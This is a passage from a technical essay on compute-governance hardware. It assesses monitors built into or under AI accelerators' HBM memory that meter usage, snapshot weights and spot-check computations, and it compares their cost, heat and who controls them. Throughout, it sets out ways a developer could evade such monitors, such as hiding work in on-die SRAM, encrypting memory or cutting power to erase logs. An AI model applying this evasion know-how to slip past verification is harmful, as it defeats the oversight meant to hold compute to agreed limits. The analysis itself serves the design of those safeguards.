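The processor would have to pause, or the snapshot would mix old data with new. A chiplet under the stack can't impose a pause, because the memory controller on the processor issues all the commands and a standard stack has no way to make the controller wait. The chiplet would have to request a pause, but it wouldn't have to rely on the processor to comply, since it would observe any write that arrived during the 13 milliseconds and could mark the snapshot as invalid.

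A processor programmed to cheat might use the warning to replace the weights first. But overwriting a full stack takes about as long as reading it. If the processor had to stop within one millisecond, it could change at most 2.8 GB of the stack's 36 GB, and the chiplet would record an unusual burst of writes.

Pauses add up in a large cluster because the accelerators work in step, so one that stops holds up the rest. If each of the 40,000 GPUs in Nvidia's example data center had one snapshot every ten days, there would be 4,000 pauses a day, totaling about 51 seconds, or 0.06% of the time. At one snapshot per GPU every hour, the pauses would take up 14% of the time unless the GPUs all stopped together.

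The thirteen milliseconds cover only reading and hashing the data inside the package. Shavit's audit also requires the developer to keep a copy, and moving Rubin's 288 GB to the host CPU would take at least a third of a second. At 4,000 snapshots a day, this copying would take up about 1.5% of the cluster's time. Copying only the weights would take less.

The developer could skip the copy if replaying the work from a checkpoint gave exactly the same bits. A June 2026 report on the publications page of MIRI, an AI risk research institute, found that the apparent randomness in GPU results comes from rounding decisions, which software can predict and reproduce exactly. That result covers inference, so training snapshots may still need copies.

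### The power needed to hash memory traffic

A chiplet could also hash all the traffic as it passes. At 2.8 TB/s, a stack carries 22.4 trillion bits per second, so each picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) the circuit uses per bit adds about 22 watts per stack.

Bitcoin mining chips give a rough figure for that energy because they do little except compute the hash function SHA-256. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) lists a chip reported to use 3.2 watts for a billion hashes per second, or 3.2 nanojoules per hash. According to *A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (2019), SHA-256 works on 512 bits at a time, and a mining circuit contains two SHA-256 units. Each mining hash therefore processes 1,024 bits, at about 3.1 picojoules per bit.

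That chip used a 65-nanometre process, and later mining chips are much more efficient. The last row of the table assumes a tenfold improvement as an illustration.

| Energy per bit | All traffic on one stack | A 1% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 picojoule | 22 W | 0.22 W |
| 3.1 picojoules (65-nanometre mining chip) | 70 W | 0.7 W |
| 0.31 picojoules (assumed) | 7 W | 0.07 W |

At the mining chip's efficiency, hashing all of Rubin's memory traffic would take 480 watts, about a fifth of the GPU's reported power. The chiplet is also hard to cool because its heat has to rise through a dozen DRAM dies to reach the cooler. If its thermal resistance were 3 degrees per watt, the invented figure used earlier for a buried die, 70 watts would heat it by an impossible 210 degrees. Hashing only a 1% sample of the traffic would heat it by about 2 degrees.

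Snapshots need very little energy because they are rare. *A 3D Memristor Architecture for In-Memory Computing Demonstrated with SHA3* (2024) gives 3.45 picojoules per bit for reading HBM2, an older generation. At that rate, reading a 36 GB stack once takes about one joule, and hashing it takes roughly one more. Taking one snapshot an hour would therefore use less than a thousandth of a watt on average.

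If every signal had to enter the chiplet and leave it again, the chiplet would spend energy passing on all the traffic, even if it hashed only a sample. The slides *Know Time To Die* put the energy use of interposer wires at 0.5 picojoules per bit, which would come to 11 watts per stack. A vertical connection is shorter and probably uses less energy. A passive tap would avoid most of this energy use, but it could not block any traffic.

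A verifier who repeated the same job might also get a different hash of the raw traffic, because a GPU's caches and schedulers can change the order of reads and writes from one run to the next. Hashing the memory's contents at a fixed point in the job avoids this problem.

### Recording the instructions

GPUs run kernels, short programs that each perform a step such as multiplying two matrices. The processor fetches kernel code from HBM, so a chiplet could record it on the way. But once the code is in its cache, the processor may run it many times without fetching it again. The CPU or the accelerator would therefore also need to declare each run to the chiplet.

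Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about ten kernels per second and that 1 KB is enough to describe each one. The log would grow by 10 KB per second, or 315 GB a year, which is over 2,000 times as much data as the simple usage meter described earlier would produce. A job made of many short kernels would produce more. If each device had to store the log of its whole cluster, it would receive 1 GB per second in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. In a cluster of a million, it would receive data faster than a solid-state drive can write it. The devices would have to analyse their logs together and keep summaries.

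Some jobs have a fixed sequence of operations, which the developer could declare in advance. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network that depend on the data, so the developer can't declare the sequence in advance. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer declare those operations as they happen.

An instruction log shows which programs the processor received. A compromised processor could run a different program from the one it received, so the log is only useful against such a processor if something checks the results.

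### Rechecking a random sample

The rechecks would work much like those in the network-card design, except that the chiplet would read inputs and results straight from the memory stack.

A single check can require very little data and computation. Suppose the processor multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices of 8-bit numbers, which takes 1.1 trillion operations. Each number in the result depends on only one row and one column, which together occupy 16 KB, and computing it takes about 16,000 operations. If the processor did something else entirely, the processor's value for it will almost certainly be wrong.

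The earlier formula for random checks applies here too. If 1% of the declared operations are false, the chance that 300 checks find at least one is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. When only a small fraction $f$ is false, reaching a 95% chance of detection takes about $3/f$ checks. At one check per second, 300 checks would take five minutes. The checks could come from chiplets all over the data center, and whether the false operations were spread evenly or concentrated on one GPU in a hundred would not matter.

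The formula assumes that every operation counts equally. A cheat could hide most of the work in a few huge operations among thousands of tiny honest ones, so the chiplets should choose operations to check in proportion to their size. They must also choose after the processor has committed to a result, since a cheat who knew which results would be checked would compute only those honestly.

Undeclared operations are harder to detect, because a sample of declarations can never include them. A chiplet in the memory path has an advantage over a network card here, because it could select a random write to memory and require proof of which declared operation produced it. Any hidden work that used HBM would then leave writes that matched no declared operation.

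False alarms could undermine these checks. If harmless rounding differences made 1% of checks fail, 300 checks would produce about three failures on a compliant machine. Allowing a margin for rounding avoids those alarms but leaves some room to hide data. Reproducing the GPU's results exactly, as in the report on MIRI's site, would remove the need for a margin, but the chiplet would have to match the GPU's rounding.

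In principle, cryptographic proofs could replace the sampling. The processor would produce a short mathematical proof that a computation was correct, which a verifier could check without seeing the data. Shavit ruled this out for large training runs in 2023 because generating the proofs would take too much computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still treats this computational overhead as the main obstacle, and also finds that memory capacity limits which workloads are feasible. Rechecking a sample takes much less computation, but it gives only probabilistic assurance and requires trust in the chiplet.

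### Each chiplet holds only a slice

GPUs spread neighbouring addresses across their memory stacks so that all the stacks can work at once. Each access to HBM moves 32 bytes, according to *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025). If a GPU sent successive 32-byte pieces to eight stacks in turn, a row of 8,192 bytes would be split into 256 pieces. The chiplet under each stack would have only 32 of them, so no chiplet could recheck even one number in the matrix example by itself.

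The chiplets could share data from their stacks. A check needs 16 KB, of which about 14 KB would come from other stacks, so even a slow link would be fast enough. The stacks have no direct wires between them today, but the chiplets could send messages through the processor if they signed and encrypted them. The processor could then block a message but not change it, and the verifier could count a blocked message as a failed check.

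The chiplets would also need a map of how the GPU assigns addresses to stacks, which the GPU's designer decides. A false map would do little to help a cheat, because the chiplets would fetch the wrong numbers and the checks would fail. But the map would have to be fixed in advance so that nobody could adjust it to make a particular check succeed.

This limit matters less for snapshots. Shavit argued that inventing a history for the parts of a model that the verifier never sees is probably about as hard for a developer as inventing one for the whole model, provided that the visible shard includes weights from more than one layer. Spreading addresses across stacks gives each stack pieces of many layers. But Shavit's argument treats the shard as a smaller working network, and scattered pieces don't form one. It would be safer for all the chiplets in a package to take their snapshots at the same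 moment and sign them together.

### Data that never reach the HBM

A processor can work on data in its on-die memory without sending the data to the HBM. This memory is SRAM, which Patel and colleagues describe as extremely fast but low in density. AMD's MI455X has 192 MB of it in its fabric and cache dies, compared with 432 GB of HBM.

The best reply to this objection is that such GPUs have little SRAM. A model with 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, would need the 192 MB on each of about 3,500 GPUs just to hold its weights. A developer who avoided the HBM this way would waste most of an expensive cluster and create a lot of traffic between GPUs, and a network monitor could record some of that traffic.

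Smaller models are easier to hide. A model with 20 billion parameters would need about 100 MI455Xs. Some accelerators have no HBM. One is Corsair, which combines 2 GB of SRAM with 256 GB of LPDDR5, the kind of memory found in laptops and phones (d-Matrix, 2025). Ten Corsairs could hold the same model in SRAM, with no HBM stack to put a chiplet under. A rule that relied on these chiplets would need a different monitor for such machines.

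Legitimate programs also keep data on the die, since a kernel may save time by performing several steps in a row and writing only the final result to HBM. The chiplet would then have to repeat the whole chain for each number it checked, which could take many times more work. Petrie and Aarne warn that checks become difficult when a result depends on something inside the accelerator that the guarantee processor can't read or trust.

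### Traffic does not give the number of operations

Memory traffic is a poor measure of computation. When a GPU generates text for a single user, it reads each weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. If the weights occupy one byte each, Rubin's full 19.2 TB/s supports only 3.8 × 10¹³ operations per second, about 0.2% of its peak. The large matrix multiplication described above reuses each number thousands of times, so at peak speed it would need only about 3 TB/s. The matrix multiplication produces about a sixth of the traffic of text generation but does more than 400 times as much arithmetic.

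The instruction log helps because it includes the sizes of the matrices. Multiplying an $a \times b$ matrix by a $b \times c$ matrix takes about $2abc$ operations, regardless of memory traffic. The rechecks show whether the processor did the work. Someone cheating can't declare a harmless job and run a hidden one in its place, because the harmless job's results have to be correct. They have to run the hidden job in whatever time is left over.

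That leftover time may be considerable. The example multiplication would take 65 microseconds on Rubin at peak speed. If it actually took 130, the extra time might be ordinary inefficiency or hidden arithmetic on data in SRAM, and the chiplet couldn't distinguish the two. It could still set bounds on the GPU's total work, which must be at least the work that passed the checks and at most the GPU's peak rate multiplied by the elapsed time. A verifier who needed certainty could apply a legal limit to the upper bound, but in this example that would count twice the work an honest developer had done. Measuring the GPU's power use might narrow the range.

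### If the processor encrypts its memory

A chiplet that received only ciphertext couldn't read instructions or recheck calculations. Hopper GPUs don't encrypt their HBM, and it is less clear whether newer GPUs do. A developer might not need the GPU maker's help to encrypt the data. Petrie and Aarne note that the kernels themselves could encrypt data before writing it to HBM and decrypt it after reading it. By their earlier estimate, this would take roughly 11% of an H100's computing capacity, an acceptable loss for hiding a valuable run.

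Snapshot auditing could still work if the memory is encrypted. A hash of the ciphertext still commits the developer to the memory's contents, and at the audit the developer could supply the unencrypted data and the key. The verifier would encrypt the data again and compare hashes. The developer couldn't cheat with a false key, because a 256-bit key is far too short to make gigabytes of existing ciphertext decrypt to a chosen set of weights. The rule would have to treat memory that the developer can't decrypt as a violation. That would be unfair if the GPU generated its own keys and erased them at every restart, because an honest developer couldn't comply.

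For live rechecks, the chiplet needs the key while the job is running. The processor and chiplet could agree on a key at start-up. The data would then stay encrypted on the wires between them, protecting it from probes, and the chiplet could still read it. If the processor used a different key, the chiplet would get noise when it decrypted the data and could report the mismatch. But the GPU's designer would have to build in this key agreement, so the chiplet would lose one of its main attractions, compatibility with any accelerator that follows the HBM standard. The chiplet would also have access to every model weight in its stack, so developers would need convincing that the finished chiplet matched its published design.

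## Custom logic in the HBM base die

Petrie's guarantee chiplet would add a die to every memory stack, and with it another bonding step that can fail. But each stack already has a base die in nearly the same place. That die used to do little more than pass data between the DRAM and the processor. Memory makers are now turning it into a logic chip and starting to design versions for individual customers. Much of its area is still unused, so a small monitor could fit there without an extra die.

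### From a memory process to a logic process

Up to and including HBM3E, manufacturers generally made base dies with the same kind of process as the DRAM above them. DRAM processes produce memory cells that hold their charge well, but logic circuits that are slow and bulky. The base die contained the physical interface to the processor (the PHY, a block of transmitters and receivers), the vertical connections to the DRAM and some test circuits. Most of the remaining area held only wiring.

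HBM4 has twice as many data lines as HBM3E, and Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup* reports that wiring them properly in a DRAM process was close to impossible. According to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026), SK hynix made its own base dies through HBM3E but now has TSMC make them in a 12-nanometre logic process. Samsung uses its own 4-nanometre process. (These figures no longer measure anything on the chip, but a smaller number means denser and more efficient circuits.) TrendForce notes that Micron still makes its HBM4 base dies in-house.

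| Maker | HBM4 base die | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Own 4 nm process | 4 nm for HBM4E, 2 nm for HBM5 |
| SK hynix | TSMC, 12 nm | Reportedly TSMC 3 nm for HBM4E, with Intel as a possible second supplier |
| Micron | In-house process | TSMC for both standard and custom HBM4E |

TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026) reports that Samsung is moving to 2 nanometres and that SK hynix is interested in 3. SK hynix has said that some reporting on its plans is untrue but has not specified which parts. Micron plans to increase production of its first HBM4E, a standard version, in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026).

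Hardwareluxx's *HBM4E und HBM5* (2026) reports that TSMC expects a 12-nanometre process to be enough for standard HBM4E, but plans to use 3 nanometres for custom HBM4E and for HBM5.

A custom HBM stack combines the usual DRAM dies with a base die designed for one customer's processor. Nvidia announced its own version, NVHBM, in August 2026. Samsung is preparing another for Meta's in-house AI chip, with a 2-nanometre base die that will handle memory control, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung’s Meta HBM Base Die* (2026). Electronics Lab reports that Samsung expects to send customers samples of its custom memory in 2027.

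### What Samsung plans to put there

Samsung presented a detailed plan for the base die at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the dimensions of an HBM4 base die as 11 by 12.8 mm and those of its PHY as more than 8 by 4 mm. The PHY therefore takes up at least 23% of the die's area of about 141 mm². In the first phase, Samsung would replace the PHY with a die-to-die link of about 8.5 by 1.5 mm, or 9% of the die. This would free an estimated 19 mm² or more on the base die, and the matching interface on the processor would also shrink.

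The first phase also moves the memory controller from the processor to the base die. Samsung's Sangwook Han estimated that controllers occupy 5–10% of a processor's area and that using this space for computing could raise performance by 10–20%. Accelerator designers therefore have a strong commercial reason to move the controller, even if no government wants a monitor beside it.

The base die has to be about as large as the DRAM dies above it, and ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that substantial area would remain unused even with the controller there. The controller could still take up all the space that the smaller link frees. If a processor die of 800 mm², close to the largest that current factories can print, used four memory stacks, its controllers would occupy 40 to 80 mm², or 10 to 20 mm² per stack.

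In the second phase, Samsung would fill some of this area with other functions. Sensors would measure temperature, voltage, manufacturing variation and ageing, and send live telemetry. The die would also get more thorough self-test circuits, connections for additional memory outside the stack, and small processors that work on data without sending it to the main processor.

Samsung wants the sensors for reliability and testing, but they could also help to check a usage log. Transistors slow down slightly over years of work, so an ageing sensor gives a rough measure of how much a chip has been used. If a chip's log showed two idle years but its base die was heavily worn, an inspector would have reason to investigate. The sensor couldn't replace a meter, because wear also depends on temperature and voltage, and the sensor can't identify which computations caused it. Voltage readings might also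 reveal attempts to disturb the monitor through its power supply. To use any of these readings as evidence, a verifier would need the base die to sign them.

Neither Nvidia nor any memory maker has announced a base-die function for metering, attestation or any other form of compute governance. Nvidia lists bandwidth, area and power as the benefits of NVHBM and does not mention monitoring. The HBM4 security feature that Tom's Hardware mentions protects against row-hammer attacks, in which a program reads one row of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. When Micron announced customisable base dies in December 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs* listed custom security algorithms among the possible uses, but presented the list as speculative.

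### What the memory controller adds

A memory controller turns the processor's requests into operations that DRAM can carry out. Suppose the processor requests 64 bytes at a certain address. The controller works out which bank, row and column contain them and queues the request. It reorders the queue to group requests for the same row. Then it sends the DRAM a precisely timed series of commands to open the row, read the data and close the row. Between accesses, it refreshes the memory cells before their charge leaks away.

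In today's accelerators, all of this happens on the processor. The base die receives only the finished commands and can't hold them back, which is why Petrie's chiplet could only request a pause for a snapshot.

A controller on the base die would change that. The processor would send a request and wait for the response, and the length of that wait already varies. A monitor beside the controller could stop the queue for the 13 milliseconds that a snapshot takes, if the link allowed such a long delay. It could also refuse requests, which would make it an interlock for everything the processor keeps in HBM. The memory could then enforce offline licensing. If a stack's licence expired, its controller would stop responding, and the processor could do very little large-scale AI work without that memory. Nvidia's objection to kill switches would apply here too.

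Metering would need little new circuitry. Memory controllers commonly have counters for reads and writes, which engineers use to find bottlenecks. A monitor could read and sign these counts, and also record requests before the controller reorders them. It would still measure only memory traffic, so it would miss arithmetic and data that stay on the processor.

Encryption might also be less of an obstacle. Server CPUs that encrypt their memory usually do so in the memory controller. If a GPU designer put that controller and its encryption on the base die, data would arrive there unencrypted or encrypted with a key the base die held. If the designer instead encrypted data on the processor, the monitor could only count memory accesses.

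Samsung wants to repair faulty memory cells by redirecting their addresses to a small fast memory on the base die. The monitor would have to read memory through this repair circuit, as the processor does. If it were on the DRAM side of the circuit, it would hash whatever the faulty cells contained instead of the real data, and an honest developer's snapshot would fail the audit.

In September 2026 SK hynix claimed that a custom stack with compute functions in its base die could speed up language models by as much as 5.15 times, according to DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix touts up to 5.15x inference gains with custom HBM* (2026). The GPU's own counters would miss operations performed on the base die, so a limit on total operations would need a meter there too. Otherwise, developers could avoid part of the limit by moving work into the memory.

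### How much area a monitor needs

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, gives a rough idea of how much die area a root of trust would need. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* cites an engineer on the project who said the original version would take up well under 1 mm² in a 7-nanometre process, which is less than 0.7% of Samsung's base die.

Caliptra has grown since then. Bryankel (2025), in *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on a Microsoft blog, gives 1,640,145 logic gates for the complete current version, about 62% of them in the encryption circuits and the parts that store and move keys. If each gate needs a quarter of a square micrometre, including space for wiring (an assumption for a 12-nanometre process), the total is

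$$1.64 \times 10^{6} \times 0.25\ \mu\text{m}^2 \approx 0.41\ \text{mm}^2$$

or 0.3% of the die. Caliptra's working memory would probably add to this.

*Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (Ciani et al., 2024) supports a more cautious estimate. It describes a chip design for a 22-nanometre process that combines OpenTitan with a Linux-capable processor and an eight-core accelerator. The whole design fits in 7.28 mm², about 5% of the base die's area. OpenTitan is the largest part, but a controller for emulated flash memory takes up about 35% of OpenTitan's area, and a monitor might not need that controller in the same form.

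One megabyte of on-die memory for the log would take up roughly another square millimetre at 12 nanometres. It would hold 4,096 records of 256 bytes, enough for almost three days at one record a minute. With the root of trust and some counters included, the monitor would occupy about 1.5 square millimetres, or 1% of the die.

This memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and fine logic processes do not support ordinary flash. The base die could instead blow one fuse at every restart and include the number of restarts in each record. At one restart a day, 3,650 fuses would last ten years. An owner could still destroy up to three days of records by cutting the power, but the next record would show the restart. Sending records to the verifier frequently would reduce the loss.

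The silicon for the circuit would cost very little. TrendForce cites an estimate by Herald Business that TSMC's HBM4 base die costs three to four times as much as one of SK hynix's DRAM dies. In a twelve-layer stack, a circuit occupying 1% of the base die would then account for about 0.2% of the cost of all the dies. The extra cost would be even lower if that area would otherwise be empty. Most of the expense would be in designing and testing the circuit.

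A root of trust of this size is fast enough to sign a log but too slow to check the contents of memory. OpenTitan's hash circuit processes 64 bytes in 80 clock cycles, or 400 MB/s at the 500 MHz that Ciani and colleagues aimed for. Hashing a new 256-byte record takes about a microsecond. Reading and hashing a full 36 GB stack would take 90 seconds, and hashing data at the 2.8 TB/s bandwidth of Micron's memory would require 7,000 such circuits. The estimate of 1% therefore applies only to metering. Snapshots and live checks would need much faster hashing circuits, which take more area and produce more heat.

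### The heat budget

Heat limits the base die more than area does, and the interface is the hottest part. ServeTheHome reports that the interface's power density will increase from 0.5 W/mm² in standard HBM4E to more than 2.0 W/mm² in standard HBM5, as the data rate roughly doubles. If Samsung's smaller link, which covers 12.75 mm², reached 2.0 W/mm², it would give off about 25 watts.

Samsung's remedy is the Heat Path Block, a separate route for heat out of the interface. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung shows first HBM5 mockup with Heat Path Block cooling* describes thermal pillars that carry heat from inside the stack to a spreader above or beside the package, so the heat doesn't have to pass through the DRAM dies. Samsung claims that a block covering more than half of the interface lowers peak temperature by more than 35%.

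That figure is hard to interpret without the starting temperature. If the 35% refers to the rise above the coolant, the interface could give off about 1.5 times as much power at the same temperature. Its power density is set to increase at least fourfold, so the block would offset only part of that increase. SK hynix says its similar design, iHBM, lowers thermal resistance by more than 30% (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Samsung bets on PIM while SK hynix keeps eye on HBM*, 2026).

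A meter could go in the cooler part of the die, away from the interface. If it drew 0.1 watts over 1.5 mm², its power density would be 0.07 W/mm², a small fraction of the interface's. But hashing all the traffic would need 7 watts per stack, even at the optimistic 0.31 picojoules per bit used earlier. Spread over 10 mm², that would be 0.7 W/mm², which is more than Samsung gives for the interface in standard HBM4E, and it would add to the heat from the memory controller.

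The spare area and cooling may not last long. Samsung already describes limited area and rising thermal density as the main difficulties in adding the small processors it wants. Once customers have filled the die with functions that make their accelerators faster, a monitor would have to displace one of those functions.

### Who would control the monitor

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron supply nearly all HBM, and their logic base dies come from TSMC, from Samsung or, in Micron's case, from its own factories. Together, South Korea and the United States could therefore impose a mandate on all three memory makers, and Taiwan could impose one on TSMC, the main outside foundry. A rule for memory would also cover accelerators from many designers, while a rule for Nvidia's GPUs alone would miss a growing part of the market. TrendForce estimates that Nvidia's share of worldwide HBM demand will fall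 from 66% in 2025 to 58% in 2026 as Google and Amazon buy more memory for their own chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (2026).

Large buyers might get a root of trust into the base die even if no law requires it. SemiAnalysis expected in 2022 that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in all compute, networking and memory-controller chips sold to their data centers. A base die that contains a memory controller could reasonably count as a memory-controller chip. Samsung has also helped develop Caliptra's key management for encrypted storage drives. But Microsoft and Google want a root of trust to protect their own data centers, and a regulator would also need it to report on those data centers.

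Custom dies make independent monitoring harder. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) explains that Nvidia designs NVHBM's controller, interface and link protocol, and the memory makers build the base die to order. Nvidia's private link also replaces the standard HBM interface, so Petrie's chiplet would not fit NVHBM without Nvidia's cooperation.

Nvidia is also selling this design to its competitors. It says Amazon's chip division will be the first outside customer and that its own future GPUs will use the same technology. Nvidia claims up to 30% more bandwidth and 15% lower memory power than standard HBM4E, but Counterpoint Research cautions that the company has not disclosed the baseline for these claims. If the advantages are real, a single company could end up designing the memory controllers for many of the accelerators that a regulator wants to monitor.

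The base die and the GPU may also come from the same foundry. Nvidia has asked all three memory makers to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process for these base dies, and Samsung has accepted, according to a Seoul Economic Daily report carried in The Business Times' *Samsung to use TSMC tech for Nvidia’s next-generation memory chips*. TSMC also makes Nvidia's GPUs. The interposer designs aimed to have the monitor and the processor come from different factories, but here both would come from the same designer and foundry. Inspectors would also find it much harder to compare the fine features of a 3-nanometre die with a published design than to compare those of a 65- or 90-nanometre monitor.

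A regulator would thus have to choose between a monitor that is independent of the GPU company and one that can observe more. The memory maker could design a monitor for a standard base die without the GPU company's help, but the controller would stay on the processor. In Nvidia's custom die, the monitor could sit next to the controller, but Nvidia would decide which signals reached it. The choice is even harder when a company makes chips for its own use. Meta will be both the customer for Samsung's custom base die and the owner of the accelerators, so the company being monitored would help specify the circuitry around the monitor.

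An open-source root of trust inside a closed base die would solve only part of this problem. Inspectors could check that the block matched its public design, but they would also have to check the wires that carry the counts to it. The memory maker still designs the DRAM dies, so it could provide a second count. Every byte that leaves those dies needs a read command, so a simple counter of read commands on the DRAM side would give a total that the controller's figures have to match. Nvidia and the memory maker would then have to cooperate to produce a false report.

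The memory makers might not be able to insist on such a counter. The Korea Times cites estimates that Nvidia takes about 65% of SK hynix's HBM but only 35% of Samsung's shipments next year. A former SK hynix executive, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *'No permanent friends'*, warned that the two Korean makers could become subcontractors that supply only memory cells if they don't lead in base dies and bonding. The current shortage gives them some bargaining power, since Nvidia can't ship GPUs without HBM. A legal requirement for all three memory makers would help more, because none of them would risk losing Nvidia's orders to a rival that left the counter out.

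A new mandate would probably also come too late for Samsung's first dies. Samsung gave no launch dates for its three phases, but it aimed to ship HBM4E samples in the second half of 2026, so the design of those dies is probably close to final. The mandate would more realistically apply to a later revision or to HBM5, and it would not affect stacks already in use.

### Chinese memory

A mandate on these three makers would not reach Chinese producers. The best known is CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. Huawei also announced in September 2025 that it had developed HBM for its Ascend accelerators. Kim Yong-seok, a professor of semiconductor engineering at Gachon University, told Korea JoongAng Daily that Chinese chip companies, including CXMT, are growing "at a frightening pace". The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, which gave Chinese accelerator designers another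 reason to use domestic memory.

This gap matters most for an agreement between the United States and China. If only Korean and American memory contained monitors, reports would cover most Western data centers and miss Chinese ones that used domestic stacks. China could require its own makers to add a monitor. They wouldn't need TSMC's best processes, because the chip by Ciani and colleagues shows that a full root of trust fits easily on a base die even at 22 nanometres. Each side would then need access to the other's base-die designs and to random samples of finished stacks. The United States would have to persuade both Nvidia and the memory makers to open their designs to Chinese inspectors.

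## Memory stacked directly on the processor

Some future accelerators may have no base die to hold a monitor. If engineers put the DRAM directly on top of the processor, the two can exchange data through short vertical connections, so there is little need for the base die that used to send those signals sideways. The main obstacle is heat. imec, a Belgian semiconductor research centre, has simulated how hot such a stack would get and which changes, including removing the base die, would cool it.

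### imec's simulation

imec presented its study at the International Electron Devices Meeting in December 2025. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) describes the model. Four HBM stacks sit on a GPU, connected to it by micro-bumps, and each stack contains twelve DRAM dies joined by hybrid bonding. The cooler is on top of the memory, so the GPU's heat has to rise through every DRAM die. imec based the pattern of heat across the GPU on industry data for AI training. For comparison, it also simulated a 2.5D package with the HBM beside the GPU and the same cooling.

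With the memory at the side, the 414-watt GPU peaked at 69.1°C. With the memory on top, it peaked at 141.7°C, far too hot for the GPU or the DRAM. imec then brought the peak down to 70.8°C with four kinds of change:

- Removing the base dies saved less than 4 degrees.
- Halving the GPU's clock frequency saved more than 20 degrees, taking the peak from 120°C to below 100°C, but slowed training by 28%.
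- Cooling the package from below as well as from above saved 17 degrees.
- Making the stack conduct heat better accounts for the remaining 30 degrees or so. imec merged neighbouring memory stacks, which removes the poorly conducting gaps between them, and improved the layout of the blank silicon that carries heat past the memory.

The saving from each change depends partly on which changes came before it, so these figures would be different in another order.

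The final temperature looks almost the same as in the 2.5D package, but the 2.5D GPU ran at full speed with cooling from only one side. imec argues that the slowdown is acceptable because a package could hold four GPUs with memory on top, compared with one or two today. Four GPUs at 72% of full speed would do about as much work as 2.9 at full speed.

Nobody has built this chip, and the simulated GPU uses much less power than current ones. In imec's model, putting the memory on top adds about 73 degrees at 414 watts, or 0.18 degrees per watt. At that rate, the same stack on a 1,200-watt GPU would add about 210 degrees before any measures to reduce the heat. Rubin reportedly uses 2,300 watts, though that power is spread over more silicon. Cooling from below also takes up space needed for the connections that bring power and data into the package, and it would make a tamper-proof enclosure harder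 to design.

### Why designers would remove the base die

Removing the base die provides only about a twentieth of imec's total temperature reduction, so heat is a weak reason to remove it, and bandwidth is a much stronger one.

An HBM4 base die has only 2,048 fast data lines to the processor, because the interposer has no room for many more. Placing the processor directly under the memory avoids this limit. *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference* (Liu, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of connections in a 3D package grows with the chip's area, whereas in a 2.5D package it grows only with the length of the chip's edge.

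*A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that hybrid bonding at a pitch of 3 micrometres allows about 110,000 connections per square millimetre, roughly 180 times the density of the vias in an HBM stack. The paper also describes a Chinese test chip with four DRAM dies on top of a 16-core processor. Each core has 16,384 data connections to the memory above it, as many as a whole Rubin GPU has to all of its HBM. Each connection carries only 0.5 gigabits per second, about a twentieth of the speed of a line in HBM4, but the connections of all 16 cores together provide 16 TB/s.

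Short, slow connections also save energy. Li and colleagues put memory access energy at 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit, 77–83% less than for HBM, which implies about 3.8 picojoules per bit for HBM. A conventional base die would send all this traffic back through a few thousand fast lines and lose most of the benefit.

Stacking memory directly on the processor removes the location that the previous two designs relied on for compute governance. Petrie's guarantee chiplet needs a standard HBM interface between the memory and the processor, and the other design needs a base die to hold its monitor.

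### Samsung's zHBM

Samsung's version of this idea is zHBM, the third phase of the base-die roadmap it presented at Hot Chips. Samsung (2026) showed a concept model in August. The memory would sit on top of the accelerator, and ServeTheHome reports that the connections would be distributed across the stack, with no PHY and no die-to-die link. In Samsung's example, a system with four zHBM stacks and a 1,200-watt GPU would save around 100 watts. Samsung's energy target for the connections is about 0.5 picojoules per bit, according to Digital Citizen's *Samsung zHBM Roadmap Targets 3D Stacking of HBM Directly on AI Accelerators*.

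Samsung's performance projections are hard to reconcile. In August, Samsung promised about eight times the performance of HBM5. A month later, Money Today's *Memory semiconductor limits surpassed by 'Technology Samsung'* (2026) reported eight times the performance of HBM4E, which Samsung expects to be half as fast as HBM5. Financial News (2026) reported data transfer only 2.3 times as fast as HBM4E's. These figures may describe different versions or measures of performance, and all are targets for a product that does not yet exist.

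Samsung also expects zHBM to have 75–90% less thermal resistance than HBM4E, according to Money Today. That seems to conflict with imec's result, but imec reports the temperature of a GPU underneath its memory, while Samsung's figure could refer to the memory stack alone.

The distributed connections are a problem for an interlock. On an HBM4 base die, everything a stack sends to the processor goes through one PHY. In zHBM, the same traffic would cross at points all over the chip, so a monitor in any one place would miss nearly all of it.

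The research designs show how many such points there could be. The Chinese test chip has 256 memory channels, 16 for each core. *Tasa* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulates a design with 768 memory banks on each DRAM die, where each bank has its own channel. In *LaMoSys3.5D* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), every channel ends at its own memory controller on the processor die. The number is partly a design choice. Designers can also let several banks share a connection, or connect only some of the DRAM layers (*DeepStack*, Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

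Samsung says customers could put their own circuits in an interlayer between the memory and the accelerator. It suggests using the interlayer to expand memory capacity or improve performance and does not mention monitoring, but a layer that covers the whole area could in principle reach every connection.

### Hashing can cost as much as moving the data

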